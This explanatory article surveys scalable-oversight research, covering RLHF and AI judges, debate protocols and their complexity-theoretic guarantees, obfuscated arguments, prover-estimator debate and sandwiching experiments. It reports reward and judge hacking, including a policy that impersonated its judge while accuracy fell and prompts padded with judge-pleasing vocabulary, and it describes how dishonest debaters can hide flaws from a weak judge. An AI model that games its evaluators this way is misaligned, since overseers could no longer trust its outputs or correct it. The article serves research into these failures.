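# Scalable oversight of AI systems in multi-agent learning settings

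## What it means to supervise AI systems that people cannot check directly

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably check unaided. Supervision means judging finished work and giving the feedback from which a system learns. Much of the research uses other AI systems to argue against the first system's answer or look for its mistakes, so that a person (or a weaker model standing in for one) has a manageable decision to make.

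Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little human direction, submits a 30,000-line change to a bank's payment system. The engineer who has to approve it can fail in two ways. She may read every line and still miss a flaw because she does not understand the agent's method of coordinating transactions well enough to find a problem with it. Or she may be able to judge any single page in an hour but be unable to keep up, because the agent submits three more changes of this size the same morning. Hiring more engineers like her would help with the volume, but not with a method that none of them understands. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) refers to both problems when it describes people losing control of an agent whose decisions have become "too complex or numerous" to oversee.

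### From scarce feedback to weaker supervisors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" for cases where a designer knows the right objective but evaluating it takes too much time or effort to do often. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants an office that would satisfy them after a few hours' close inspection, but nobody will inspect for hours after every training episode. Training therefore relies on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by pushing the mess under the rug. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the framework the paper discusses at most length, the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes, say a random tenth, but researchers score it on all of them. The owner in this set-up lacks time rather than ability, and could judge the robot's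 work correctly after a long enough inspection.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that for artificial general intelligence, oversight becomes a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort, because designers may no longer be able to tell good behaviour from deception. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as how to supervise a system that may be better than people at most of the skills its task requires. The older focus on efficiency and effort persists in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which describes supervision under limited resources and bandwidth. LessWrong's community wiki entry *Scalable Oversight* defines the term by its usual method, AIs that supervise each other. A definition broad enough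 to cover all these uses is supervision in which the supervisor cannot reliably check the output unaided, whether from lack of skill or lack of time.

### How a judge's mistakes get into training

Human feedback commonly reaches a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model under training, which engineers call the policy, writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. Engineers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. It assigns each answer a number, and the wider the gap between two numbers, the higher the predicted chance that a person would pick the better-scored answer. From then on the policy can write answers by the thousand without anyone reading them: the reward model scores each one, and every training step makes high-scoring answers a little more probable. A common version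 of the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π₀ is the policy as it stood before this stage, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there for a reason. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, recalls an early experiment in summarising Reddit posts in which optimising the learned reward "too hard" produced repetitive and offensive summaries.

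In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces people as the judge, and its verdict determines the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on competition-style mathematics this way. They sampled the judge eight times on each solution and set the reward to the share of votes that accepted it, so six acceptances earned 0.75. The pressure to use AI judges comes from the volume of behaviour that needs checking. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), careful human oversight will be too expensive to apply to every action, even during training, and the cheaper AI judges will typically be weaker than the systems they judge. Training can do without a judge only where a program can compare the final answer with a key or run a test, an approach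 called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

If a judge's errors were random, they would mostly slow learning down, because correct answers would still earn more on average. Systematic errors are worse because a policy can learn to exploit them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, but 95% of wrong ones that open with a certain confident phrase. A policy that solves 70% of its problems and never uses the phrase earns 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 on average. A policy that solves nothing and always uses the phrase earns 0.95. Because training is guided only by the reward, it will favour the phrase once the policy produces it often enough for the extra reward to have an effect. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning more reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. They call it judge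 hacking when the errors are in a judge's verdicts.

The proviso "often enough" explains a good deal about the length of training. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) counts hacking as the share of outputs that are wrong by the known answer and yet accepted by the judge, and records an event when that share rises at least five percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks. Against a judge with a deliberate hole in it, exploitation set in at step 150 of 300, after about 300 accepted samples of the trick. An unseeded policy, without priming towards the trick, produced it only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never learned it. So a loophole can sit in a judge for a long time, and more training means more chances to stumble on it. (These runs had no drift penalty, which makes them a fairly permissive test.)

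In the mathematics experiment of Kenton and colleagues, reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had begun to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The researchers say they cannot explain in detail why the policy learns mathematics for a while and then turns to persuasion, and the arithmetic above gives only the direction of the incentive.

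Hacking does not require changes to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one loop in which an automatic optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every rationale was surrounded by boilerplate full of vocabulary the judge favoured. That judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small subset its developers used for tuning, but 51.9% of the time on the full set. A spot check of a judge can therefore badly understate the errors an optimiser could exploit.

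### Several agents and one verdict

The multi-agent proposals are based on the idea that a weak judge could use help from a model as strong as the one it is judging. A generator produces an answer, a critic points out flaws in the answer, and the judge reads both and decides. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before the judge. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling build up the supervisor's assistance in stages.

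One model can act as both generator and critic. In self-play, copies of the model take these opposing roles under different instructions and learn from the outcome, so the critic can draw on whatever the generator has learned. However, training for one role may interfere with the other because both use the same weights.

Players with opposed roles need opposed rewards. In the mathematics experiment, the generator's reward r is its share of the judge's votes, and the critic receives 1 − r. If six of eight votes favor the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The rewards always add to one, so this is a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Subtracting a half from each reward would make the game zero-sum without changing either player's best strategy.

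An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Overman and Bayati use the idea within Markov games, where several agents act in a shared sequence of situations and each agent's reward depends on what all of them do. The designer of an oversight game wants its equilibria to consist of honest, useful behaviour, which depends on the judge. If a judge always sided with the longer text, both players would write at enormous length in equilibrium, and the verdict would carry no information about the truth. Learning may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Overman and Bayati can rely on convergence because in their games any gain a player makes by changing strategy raises one shared quantity by the same amount. This property holds for all fully cooperative games. Players who contest a single verdict may instead keep cycling through strategies without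 settling, as learners of rock, paper, scissors can.

The extra agents discussed so far help people supervise, but agents can also need supervision themselves, and there may be too many for people to read everything they produce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in its definition of an agentic system, which people check far less often than it acts. Overman and Bayati's game also addresses where to direct limited attention. At each step, an agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a person chooses whether to trust or oversee it. A critic that improves one verdict does not solve the problem of ten thousand unread logs, and critics also produce text that somebody may have to read.

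### Imitating a supervisor who is too weak

For many tasks of interest, no AI system yet outperforms every available expert, so researchers put the supervisor at a disadvantage, for example by withholding information. In the reading-comprehension tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the arguing models see an article and the judge does not. The models may quote from the article, and a tool verifies the quotations. This information gap is easy to create and control, but Kenton, Siegel and colleagues point out that it is artificial, since superhuman systems would differ from people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to a document.

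The alternative is a capability gap, in which the judge sees everything but is a weaker model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue before judges ranging from small open models to GPT-5.2. They used general benchmark rankings as evidence of the gap but acknowledge that this measure is limited. Such rankings do not establish which model is better at a particular task. In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the judge working alone solved 66.7% of the validation problems, slightly more than the policy could at the start, and the policy overtook it only with training.

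Sandwiching, which Cotra proposed, keeps people as the supervisors. Researchers choose a task at which a model is potentially better than one group of people and worse than another, such as programming puzzles that the model may solve better than people who cannot code but worse than professional engineers. The non-experts must use the technique being tested to get expert-quality work out of the model. The experts only grade the result at the end. In the comments on the original post, Cotra endorsed a strict reading that bars all expert data from training. A commenter there objected that the problem is centuries old. When a business owner who knows what he wants writes a contract with a lawyer who knows the law, the result is usually worse than what an owner trained in law would write.

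Bowman and colleagues tried a relaxed version. Participants could only chat with a fixed 52-billion-parameter assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole story. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

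| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, as a sandwiching experiment requires. But the sample was ten people, and the researchers left out two of them, one per task, because they did better than the model without its help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of a superhuman system could not do, although accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the work. The effect on confidence is more worrying. On MMLU, participants' confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, and the answers about which the group as a whole was most certain, at 99%, were right 81% of the time.

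### Known answers, baselines and the gap recovered

Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers, although the field is concerned with questions nobody can answer. Researchers need the known answers, or ground truth, to tell whether a policy has learned mathematics or learned to impress the judge. They keep the answers out of training because a developer who had them would train on them directly and would not need a judge. A developer without them also cannot see when accuracy peaks and stop there, so a method has to hold up under continued training. Because the experiments require known answers, the evidence comes from mathematics and multiple choice, while the need is greatest in open-ended research or questions of value, where a persuasive wrong answer may be much harder to tell from a right one.

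Tests of an oversight protocol also need a baseline. One is consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer and the judge questions it, with no opposing model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position as this judge. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. In 2024 they also let the consultant choose its side, and the judge was equally convinced whether the choice was right or wrong. Training on such verdicts would risk reinforcing the consultant's existing mistakes. The judge answering alone is a harder baseline, and a protocol that beats consultancy but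 not the unaided judge has not yet shown that its arguments help.

To compare methods across tasks, researchers often report the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the result of perfect supervision, or of the closest available substitute. Suppose training against a plain judge gives a baseline accuracy of 60%, training on the true answers gives a ceiling of 80%, and a new method gives 70%. The new method has then recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A score of 0 means no gain over the baseline, 1 means the method matches the ceiling, and a negative score means it did worse than the baseline.

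The fraction of the gap recovered does not show how large the gap is. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report for debate training in 2026 comes from peak accuracies of 72.6% for RLAIF, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR. The gap between RLAIF and RLVR is under five points, so an error of one point in the debate figure would change the fraction by about 0.2. The choice of baseline matters as much. On the MMLU figures in the table, people with the model recover 0.55 of the distance to the experts if the baseline is a person alone, and 0.40 if it is the model with its best prompting.

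## What the theory of debate guarantees, and under which assumptions

The theory of debate begins with *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. Two agents see the same question, and each gives an answer of its own choosing. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which agent gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and copies of one model can play both sides, as in the self-play that produced superhuman Go programs. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

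Suppose two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only this one path through the tree of possible arguments, not a full comparison of beaches, prices and temperatures. If both agents are strong, the path they pick is evidence about the rest of the tree. This depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard the claim as empirical, and it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

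### How far a limited judge can reach

To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm and used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, n. For a question of 100 symbols, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while an exponential one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

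NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. A filled-in sudoku, for example, is quick to check. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

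A polynomial-time judge H working alone can decide only questions that are easy to begin with. If one agent may hand it a proof x, it can decide questions in NP, because it only has to check whether H(q, x) = 1 for the question q. An opponent who may reply to x takes it a step further, and with more rounds the condition for a "yes" becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The debater arguing for "yes" can win if it can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of the opponent's replies, so that the judge ends up saying yes whatever the opponent says. By a textbook result, conditions of this form can express every problem in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. So for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

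Adding up a list of numbers shows how debate can let a judge settle a question it couldn't check alone. Suppose the question is what 1,024 numbers add up to, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. The claimant gives a total of 51,300, but the true total is 51,200. The claimant must also give a total for each half of the list, say 25,600 and 25,700, and the judge checks that these add up to 51,300. Because the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too. The challenger names a wrong half, and the claimant has to split it into two claims about 256 numbers each. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single number, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the judge looks it up. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. If the claimant had told the truth, every half total would have been right, and the challenger would have lost whichever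 half it named.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to count the prime numbers up to 2ⁿ. For n = 300, this range contains more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet the debate needs only about 300 rounds. The judge has little work because the debaters do the computation. To know which half is wrong, the challenger must have the correct totals, and every known method of computing them for the primes takes exponential work. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this and call the complexity results analogies.

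In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little the judge has to read under this assumption. In their protocol, the claimant writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, the challenger gives the address of one that is wrong, and the judge checks that one. With s operations, the judge reads log₂ s bits for the address and three more for the check, which comes to about 43 bits for a trillion operations. They prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide everything in PSPACE, and slightly more because their model allows some fixed extra information for each question length. Their headline figure of around 20 queries for a million-bit input is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit. The actual number rises slowly with the size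 of the computation that checks the debate. Reading a bit of a formal transcript is also a much smaller task than making a considered judgement, and they leave open whether debates between language models would require anywhere near as little of the judge.

### From an algorithm to a person

These proofs assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues discuss at length what could go wrong without these assumptions. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. A judge might be able to check each step of a long debate but not understand the whole. Training could also cycle. Both agents might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, which would let one of them start lying again and win for a while. Halving also fails for random processes. If the question is how a noisy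 simulation usually ends, a dishonest agent can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the final result is very improbable.

Their one experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image classifier that received only a few pixels. Two players who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge alone was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. In debates over six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

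These pairs somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the judge had to choose among ten digits when working alone but only between two in a debate (although the liar could pick the most promising of nine false labels). When the liar did not have to commit to a label, and any wrong digit counted as its win, the honest player won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. No model learned to debate. Both players searched through 10,000 possible continuations per move, with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested near-optimal play against a fixed judge but not whether self-play would find it. Experiments with language models came later.

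### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people before human judges. Barnes and Christiano found several problems and changed the rules to deal with them, but they had no fix for one. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They suspected that this "obfuscated argument" problem would limit both debate and iterated amplification.

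In the standard example, a number N is the product of two very large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that N is not prime but does not find its factors, and RSA encryption depends on how hard they are to find. The claimant says that N is prime. It divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The challenger knows from the test that one of these ten claims is false, but neither debater can tell which. So the challenger guesses a range, the claimant splits it into ten smaller ones, and the challenger guesses again. After six rounds, there is a one in a million chance that the chosen range still contains the factor. In nearly every debate, the judge therefore ends up checking a true claim and awards the win to the claimant, even though N is not prime.

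The sum of 1,024 numbers had the same structure, but in that example the challenger could work out which half was wrong. The proof that debate works relies on a false claim having a false part and on the challenger naming that part. Debaters with unlimited computing power can always name it, but real debaters can fail to do so even when both know that a flaw exists.

In this example, the challenger could convince the judge by presenting the Miller–Rabin test, if the rules allowed it. In other cases, the challenger has good reason to doubt a long argument but no quick way to demonstrate the problem. The judge cannot side with the challenger whenever it says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say this about any long, correct argument.

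### Writing out the whole argument

The first repair limits how much work the honest debater must do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) required a protocol in which the honest side can win using polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater does roughly as much work as solving the problem takes, and the judge does much less.

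The theory also had to account for human judgement, because nobody can write an algorithm that decides whether a contract clause is fair or a study is badly designed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that anyone can query without seeing how it works. Some well-known theorems about a single untrusted prover fail when computations can query an arbitrary oracle, including the theorem that a polynomial-time judge can check anything in PSPACE. Competition between two debaters makes these theorems unnecessary.

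In the simplest version, everyone agrees on a procedure for solving the problem, some steps of which require human judgement. The claimant carries it out and writes down every step. The challenger points to a step that departs from the procedure, and the judge checks only that step. A dishonest claimant cannot hide a flaw, because an honest challenger can carry out the same procedure in about the same time and find the first point where the two records differ. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements, however long the record is.

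People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version uses probabilities. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one step is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The claimant leaves out a study and states that three quarters of human raters would agree it is flawed. If the challenger disputes this, raters look at that study, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

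Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long procedure, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a limit on how fast they do. If every human probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most about K points. The number of human judgements then grows with K², and it does not depend on the length of the procedure as long as K does not. It can still be large. The protocol as written requires 192 × (150K)² × log 100 samples of the disputed judgement, which for K = 1 is about 20 million. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones, so this figure is a poor guide to what a well-designed system would need. But the theorem does not guarantee that a handful of raters would be enough.

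The need for a written record is a larger limitation, because the guarantee covers only arguments that a person with enough patience could have checked from beginning to end. For the 30,000-line change to the bank's payment system, the coding agent would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. A very capable system might also reach correct conclusions by routes that have no such record. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both of these as open problems. They also list a third that matters a great deal for training, which is that the theorem allows for judgements that vary at random, but not for an oracle that is wrong about some of the questions.

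### Asking for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in 2025, returns to splitting claims into parts so that nobody has to write out the whole argument, but it changes the opponent's task. In the current version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims, and an estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

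If the prover says "too low", it earns the outcome minus the estimate, where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If it says "too high", it earns the estimate minus the outcome. If it says "about right", it earns nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. A human judgement decides the outcome only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws an outcome from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover gains if the estimator's numbers at one level are inconsistent with those at the next.

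In the prime number example, the estimator can determine that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, but not which one. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the ten claims that a range contains no factor, and adds that exactly one claim is false, which is consistent with its view that N is not prime. The prover then has to show where the estimator is wrong. Suppose it challenges one of the probabilities as too low. It gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if the range contains the factor. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Challenging the probability as too high also gives an average of zero. To do better, the prover would have to locate the factor, which it is no more able to do than the estimator.

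The general theorem has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for any prover strategy, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, which keeps the prover's reward for wrong answers close to zero. This estimator needs more computation than the prover by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the splits have to be small. Completeness, which requires a further condition, guarantees that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim it raises can always earn at least a certain reward.

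### Stable arguments

The condition is called ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being changed from its true value, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. This must hold for every ε and however the changes are correlated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate ρ with the claim that most published studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them find it effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority. If a random quarter were wrong, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being overturned and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand. By contrast, in a chain of ten steps that must all hold, an error in any one step is enough to change the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

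Any argument with q subclaims is at least q-stable, because its conclusion cannot change unless one of the subclaims does. The stability condition is therefore a matter of degree, and the degree affects how many debates are needed before training gets a useful signal. That number grows like ρ to the power of the number of levels. With six levels, it is about 4,000 debates for ρ = 4 and a million for ρ = 10.

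To see why the honest prover needs stability, suppose that N is prime. The prover makes the same ten claims about the same ten ranges, and this time all of them are true. An estimator can still give each claim a probability of 0.9 and maintain that exactly one is false. It is then completely wrong about N but only slightly wrong about each range, and the prover can penalize it only for the slight error. If the protocol uses a smaller ρ than this argument has, this penalty may be too small to make honesty the better strategy. Soundness does not require stability, because an estimator facing a false argument can hold the prover's reward down whether or not the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that they need stability for usefulness and not for safety. Without it, the protocol rejects some correct arguments but still does not reward false ones.

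Rejecting correct arguments is a sensible way for a safety method to fail, but it makes the method less useful. It may reject mathematical proofs, for example, because they typically depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit machine-checked proofs for claims of this kind and use prover-estimator debate for less exact claims, such as conclusions drawn from many noisy studies. It is unclear how many real questions fit neatly into either group.

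The theory is also quite new. Its first version, a preprint, defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem did not hold. Chen, Li and Xun, who have since become coauthors, found the error and corrected it with a definition that uses the probability of each subclaim separately. The corrected guarantee applies on average over many questions, so a wrong answer may still earn a higher reward than a right one in any single debate.

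The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to get one, which matters more to anyone who wants to use the protocol. The proof constructs the estimator through a form of gradient descent that consults the true answers at every step, a procedure that, according to the paper, nobody could run. A real estimator would have to come from ordinary training.

### An attempt to train it

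In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to do this with language models, working from the 2025 version of the theory. They used the QuALITY story questions from Bowman and colleagues' experiment. The prover claims that an answer is correct and splits that claim into subclaims about the story. The estimator, which can also see the story, gives probabilities. In place of a human judge, two commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked each debate's final claims several times and took a majority vote.

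The prover and estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model by current standards. Training ran for up to 100 iterations. In every iteration, the estimator learned to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (always answering 0.5 gives 0.25). The prover learned only in every fifth iteration, by reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The estimator updated more often because, in the theory, the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response to it.

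Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its drift from the original model stayed almost flat, so a frozen copy would probably have done about as well. Versions with three and eight billion parameters had the same problems, and the largest needed four days and 200 GB of graphics memory for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all near 0.5.

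Guan and Hou conclude that what gradient training learns does not match the game's incentives. Training can fail to reach the best available strategy if the reward gives the model no usable direction in which to improve. They trace the failure to four assumptions of the theory.

| What the theory assumes | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives well-calibrated probabilities | Its Brier score varied widely and did not reliably improve |
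| The prover splits claims into stable, relevant subclaims | Subclaims drifted away from the claim above them |
| Each player finds its best response to the other | The prover barely changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
| The judge is reliable at the end of the debate | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

These failures probably made each other worse. Incoherent subclaims are hard to judge, the estimator learns little from noisy judgements, and a prover facing a random estimator has no consistent error to exploit.

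Guan and Hou call the problem structural rather than just a matter of scale, but their evidence for this is fairly thin. Their one-billion-parameter prover was updated only once every five iterations, which gives at most about twenty updates. The policy in *Which Loopholes Get Found* needed about 150 steps to start exploiting the deliberate flaw in its judge. Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that settle into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed. They report training measurements but do not compare final accuracy with the two baselines they describe, a single model and a conventional debate. They themselves list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the lack of learning.

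So the experiment is weak evidence against the protocol and better evidence that the theory leaves out something essential. The estimators did not become calibrated even with direct supervision on whether subclaims were true, which is more help than the protocol provides. Guan and Hou suggest first making sure that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are good, and only then training the two models against each other. They would leave obfuscated arguments until last. Their debates did not include any, so the experiment did not test prover-estimator debate on the weakness it was designed to repair.

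## Debates between fixed models before a weaker judge

In a simpler test of debate, researchers do no further training. They instruct existing models to argue, show the transcript to a weaker judge, and count how often the judge answers correctly. This can show whether the arguments help the judge, but only training experiments can settle whether a model rewarded for winning would keep producing helpful arguments.

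The early studies used the QuALITY story questions and did not show the judge the story. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer the questions. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story. In 2024, Khan and colleagues showed that debates between strong language models also helped weaker models acting as judges, and that the judges did even better when the debaters were more persuasive.

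Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also see the story, so part of the gain probably came from debaters supplying evidence from it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding tasks, where the judge lacked ability rather than access to a document. On these tasks, debate's lead over consultancy was smaller, and debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

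Other studies used a single critic with no opponent. Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested it on code. Both found that a model's written critiques help people find flaws, although some critiques described problems that did not exist.

### Choosing a fair comparison

Much of debate's apparent success depends on which form of consultancy it is compared with. Suppose a judge believes a lone consultant 90% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer on half the questions, the judge is right 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of the time. If the consultant instead argues for the answer it thinks is correct, and is right on 80% of questions, the same judge is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A debate that brings the judge to 65% accuracy is therefore 15 points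 better than the first form of consultancy but 9 points worse than the second.

The second arrangement, which Roger proposed in 2024 under the name of open consultancy, removes this handicap.

Open consultancy also has its own weakness, because its accuracy depends heavily on the honesty of present models, which is what oversight is supposed to secure. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary protocol in which an AI system picks whichever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent without providing any oversight.

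They propose measuring the advantage that a protocol gives to telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the agent argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the agent argue for that instead. The two need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. If the judge ends up at 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, the difference is about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1 and scores zero. In a debate between two copies of one model who speak at the same time, swapping the sides leaves the transcript unchanged, so p(false) = 1 − p(true) and the measure rises and falls with the judge's ordinary score.

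Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and the judge's unaided opinion on 100 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and some of the agents had a calculator. Debate gave truth-telling the largest advantage over lying. Consultancy did worse than the judge's unaided opinion, apparently because conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead. The experiment is a small demonstration, and its measure assumes that a model lies about as well when told to as it would if it meant to deceive.

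### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy on tasks where the judge sees everything. In both, a generator writes a solution and the judge decides whether it is correct. In consultancy, the generator defends its solution over two rounds. In debate, a critic (the same model in another role) first decides whether it agrees with the solution, and then the generator and critic speak at the same time in each round.

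This setup differs from the game in debate theory because the critic may agree and both sides can win. The instructions for the coding tasks call the exercise a collaborative review.

The coding tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks were the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and the result must match the correct answer exactly.

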